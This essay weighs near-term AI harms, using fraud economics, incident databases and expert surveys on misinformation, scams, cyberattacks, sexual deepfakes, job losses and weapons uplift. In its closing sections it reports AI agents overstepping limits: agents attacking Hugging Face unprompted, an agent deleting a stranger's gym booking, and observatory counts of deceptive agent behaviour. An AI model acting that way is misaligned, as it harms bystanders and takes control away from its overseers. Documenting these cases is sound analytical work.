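Fraudsters can call or message a victim directly, so they don't need a story to spread, and they do better if nobody else hears it. The quality of a fake matters more in fraud than in politics, because the victim isn't looking for a story that flatters their side and will act only if the voice sounds like their daughter or their boss. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after joining a video call on which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. Calling the finance chief back on a known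 number would probably have exposed the fraud.

Production cost also matters more in fraud, because much of the work is conversation. Suppose one contact in 5,000 ends in a payment and the average victim loses $2,000. Each contact is worth 40 cents to the criminal. The scheme loses money if a person writes the messages at 50 cents a contact, but it makes 35 cents a contact if a chatbot writes them for 5 cents, and the criminal then has reason to contact as many people as possible. Cheaper conversation can therefore make it profitable to target people whom criminals used to leave alone, such as those who have little money or speak a less common language.

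Scammers have begun to automate this work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. People wrote some of its messages with ChatGPT, and an automated chatbot handled others. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, covers an earlier "task scam", which offered victims easy paid work and then asked them for money. The operators, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent recruiters. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than scammers use it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much money is lost to scams or saved by spotting them.

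Demand still matters in some fraud. Romance scams work on people who want a partner, and investment scams on people who hope to get rich. A family-emergency call needs only a parent who answers the phone, so the sceptics' argument about demand applies to it least.

People reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025, up from $16.6 billion for 2024. Complaints identified as involving AI accounted for about $890 million of the 2025 total, or roughly 4 per cent. Even if none of that money would have been lost without AI, it would account for only about a fifth of the year's increase.

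The true share could be much higher, because a victim who received a fluent message in their own language would have no reason to suspect a chatbot wrote it. Many victims also never report a fraud. But criminals would have stolen some of the $890 million without AI, so the figure doesn't measure what AI added. Fraud losses were already in the billions when scammers had to write every message themselves.

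## How false information ranks against other near-term harms

Some people rank false information above the other harms AI is likely to cause in the next few years. Testing that ranking requires comparing fake videos, bad answers and scams with those other harms. Counts of reported incidents give the ranking some support, and surveys of experts give it rather less.

### What the incident databases contain

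The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Its editors work from news reports, many of them sent in by the public, and give each event one numbered entry no matter how many outlets covered it. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Daniel Atherton (2026), one of the editors, sorted the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 into ten themes.

| Theme | Entries | Share |
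| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in court filings, policy papers and journalism | 19 | 13% |
| Robotaxis, robots and other machines | 18 | 12% |
| Fake sexual images | 12 | 8% |
| Other misuse of people's images, voices and data | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 | 7% |
| Agents and hacking | 11 | 7% |
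| Decisions by police, armies and other institutions | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

The share that concerns false information depends on what you count. Political influence alone accounts for 17 per cent. Adding invented quotations and citations in formal documents brings the total to 30 per cent, and adding scams brings it to 48 per cent. Deception in the broad sense is therefore the most commonly reported harm, at least in this batch, but the case for ranking political misinformation first is much weaker.

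Even the 17 per cent figure partly reflects how Atherton searched. Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and went looking for earlier cases. Without those 14, the political share would be about 8 per cent. Atherton warns against using the themes to measure how often each harm happens.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The editors added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. By mid-November the newest entry was number 1828, about 210 above the last one in Atherton's July batch. Some of these entries concern older events.

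*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while incidents in which people used AI maliciously had risen eightfold since 2022. These figures come from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that uses a language model to sort incidents by type of risk. Its "misinformation" category mainly covers systems that mislead people by accident. Scams and disinformation campaigns are counted under "malicious actors", so the drop in misinformation incidents does not show whether deliberate deception rose or fell.

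Most of the malicious cases involve money or personal attacks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* puts 329 of the 426 in a category that covers fraud, scams, targeted manipulation and sexual images made to humiliate someone. In the tracker, that category's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

### What the counts leave out

The database counts each entry as one incident, regardless of how much harm it involved. In November 2026 it added a case in which prosecutors accuse members of a Taiwanese romance-scam ring of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of about $28 million. It also added a crash in which a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and nobody was hurt.

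The totals also depend on the method. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor whose software groups news articles about the same event (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). By mid-November it listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, partly because it also counts hazards, which are events that could have done harm but didn't. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, so some of the rise in incidents must come from journalists writing more about AI in general.

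Atherton told Booth that the published cases are only a fraction of what people experience. Journalists cover events that have a victim, a date and preferably a picture, so some kinds of harm are more likely to go unreported. A deepfake of a prime minister selling cryptocurrency easily qualifies for coverage, but a chatbot that gives somebody the wrong tax deadline doesn't, and neither does a company that quietly stops hiring junior staff. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that its tracker, which rates one incident at a time, misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

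The databases probably understate everyday misinformation by a wide margin, but they understate several other harms too. They are good for showing that a harm exists and what form it takes, though I wouldn't use them to rank harms by size.

### What experts and the public put first

The most detailed ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 AI experts conducted over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. These experts rated how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by late 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that governments and companies took no new measures.

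False or misleading information came fifth, with an average of 3.44. The top three risks all scored 3.49, so the order of the first five means very little. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe varied much more between risks. Saeri and colleagues report an average estimate of 12.8 per cent for false information, against 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5 per cent for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems' ability to do things like hack, design weapons or copy themselves.

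That list of dangerous capabilities also includes deception, so the top-ranked risk covers part of the information claim. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts rated false information, disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality as three separate items. The last two did not make the top five.

I'd treat the percentages with caution because "catastrophe" covers harms of very different sizes. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of something like democratic norms. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so by their standards a million deaths is about a hundred times as bad as $100 billion in damage. An expert who expected a huge wave of fraud and one who expected an engineered pandemic could give the same answer.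 Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the percentages as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which would imply at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published on 14 January 2026, is the most quoted ranking and covers every kind of global risk. Asked which risk was most likely to set off a global crisis in 2026, more than 1,300 experts put misinformation and disinformation fifth, behind economic confrontation between countries, war, extreme weather and polarisation (IT-Online's *Geoeconomic risks rise in new age of competition* (2026)). Polarisation got 7 per cent of the answers, according to The Indian Express' *Global Risks Report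 2026* (2026), so misinformation got at most 7 per cent.

Misinformation ranks higher when respondents rate severity over a longer period, coming second over two years and fourth over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI", a separate item, ranks 30th over two years and fifth over ten. This fits the information claim quite well, since these experts expect false information to become a problem sooner than other effects of AI. But the misinformation they rated includes the kind people make without AI.

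Other surveys asked about each danger separately.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result for false information | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | How much concern does each of 11 scenarios deserve? | 86% said substantial or extreme | 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses |
| 1,013 AI experts (Pew) | 2024 | How concerned are you about this? | 70% extremely or very | 25% for job losses |
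| 5,410 American adults (Pew) | 2024 | The same | 66% extremely or very | 56% for job losses |
| 4,446 American adults (Reuters/Ipsos) | August 2025 | Does this worry you? | 77% worried about AI stirring up political chaos | 71% for people permanently out of work |

These results show that false information is the AI problem researchers most readily agree on. They support the information claim less strongly than they seem to, because respondents could say they were very worried about every problem. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's question about 2026 made people choose one risk, and few chose misinformation.

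Everyone in these surveys also answered before the war in Iran and before AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, doesn't rank risks. Bengio and colleagues say in it that people use AI to manipulate others, but that the practice isn't widespread. In a newer survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries, the United Nations found that concern about AI and other new technologies had risen sharply, including concern that they will concentrate power. Inaction on climate change still ranked first among 28 risks.

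### Five rivals

Of the harms that might rank as high as false information, cyberattacks have changed fastest. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic's own estimate is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If that is right, the same number of hackers could run a much larger campaign.

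Harm to vulnerable users is harder to measure because they may already have been in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. A bad answer could hurt any of these people and a good one might help some of them, but the estimate doesn't measure how many were hurt.

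AI is producing sexual images of people without their consent in very large numbers. Booth cites an estimate that in early January 2026, after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. Users had been asking it to sexualise pictures of real women and children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and xAI then restricted the feature. The AI Incident Database's 12 entries on sexual images over three months don't reflect that scale. Unlike a political fake, which fails if nobody believes it, a fake nude picture of a pupil harms them even if all the classmates passing it round know it is fake.

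The evidence on lost jobs is strongest for the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in a 2025 study of American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Other things could explain some of the gap, such as companies cutting back after hiring too many programmers during the pandemic. But even if AI explains only half of it, far more people have lost a job opportunity than appear in any incident database.

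Help with weapons has caused the least recorded harm but has the largest possible toll. AISI found that people without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from chances, so if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34 per cent of the AI group would have. A workable plan is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

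### Criminals with agents, or agents by themselves

Security specialists often accept that AI agents are dangerous but think the danger comes from whoever is directing them. Watkins, the consultant who doubted that a top model would soon roam the internet, told Live Science in May 2026 that self-copying AI was probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen logins and attacks through software suppliers. Watkins also called self-copying AI a warning of where those threats were heading.

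Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. Cases of agents acting against instructions are also common. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring group set up with money from AISI, collects cases that people describe on X. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026) reports more than 1,600 cases in 2026, with over 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. In one, an OpenClaw agent trying to get its owner into a morning class at an Australian gym removed a stranger from the waiting list. It apologised but couldn't put the stranger back. Marcus's *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies have recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents involving agents.

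Most of these cases caused no known serious harm, and the Observatory defines lost control loosely, counting any case with clear signs of deceptive or manipulative behaviour. Watkins's ranking still looks right based on the damage so far. One romance-scam ring allegedly took $28 million, probably more than all the waiting-list incidents combined.

The ranking is less reliable as a forecast. As an agent gets better at breaking into computers, it becomes both more useful to criminals and more dangerous when it misreads its instructions. The database's July entries include a ransomware operation that a language model reportedly ran, and cases like that will be hard to classify as either misuse or malfunction.

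### Likely and important

Much of the argument about which AI harm is the "real" one comes from mixing up two rankings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm A is certain to happen and costs 1 unit, while harm B has a 1 per cent chance of happening and costs 1,000 units. The expected cost is the chance multiplied by the size:

- A: 1 × 1 = 1 unit
- B: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units

A is a hundred times as likely as B but a tenth as important. A is the realistic harm, but a government should worry more about B, even though B will probably never happen.

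This ranking is fragile because B outranks A only if B's chance is above 1 in 1,000. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 should rank A first, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event precisely enough to say who is right. The ranking also depends on the period covered. If A happens every year and B's 1 per cent chance covers the whole decade, A causes 10 units of harm over the decade, the same as B's expected harm.

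A correct ranking by importance doesn't settle where to spend money. Suppose harm B is ten times as large as harm A, but a million pounds would prevent half of A and only a hundredth of B. Spending the money on A would prevent five times as much harm. Someone could therefore think engineered viruses are the worse danger and still put the next million into stopping phone scams, because banks already know how to do that.

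Saeri and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Their experts gave false information almost the same average severity as the top three risks but a much smaller chance of catastrophe, so they must have expected it to do moderate or severe damage more often.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The rankings matter more if attention is scarce. Richards and colleagues argued that prioritizing extinction risk takes effort away from present harms, an argument that includes a testable claim about people.

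Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. Participants then rated how much various AI risks worried them.

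Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, at least in the minutes after reading.

The survey experiment is good evidence against the version of the argument in which frightening stories make the public forget about biased software and fake news, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its session on one bill can't spend it on another, and a research grant goes to one project. Richards and colleagues were writing about governments and researchers, and the experiment can't show how either divides its time.
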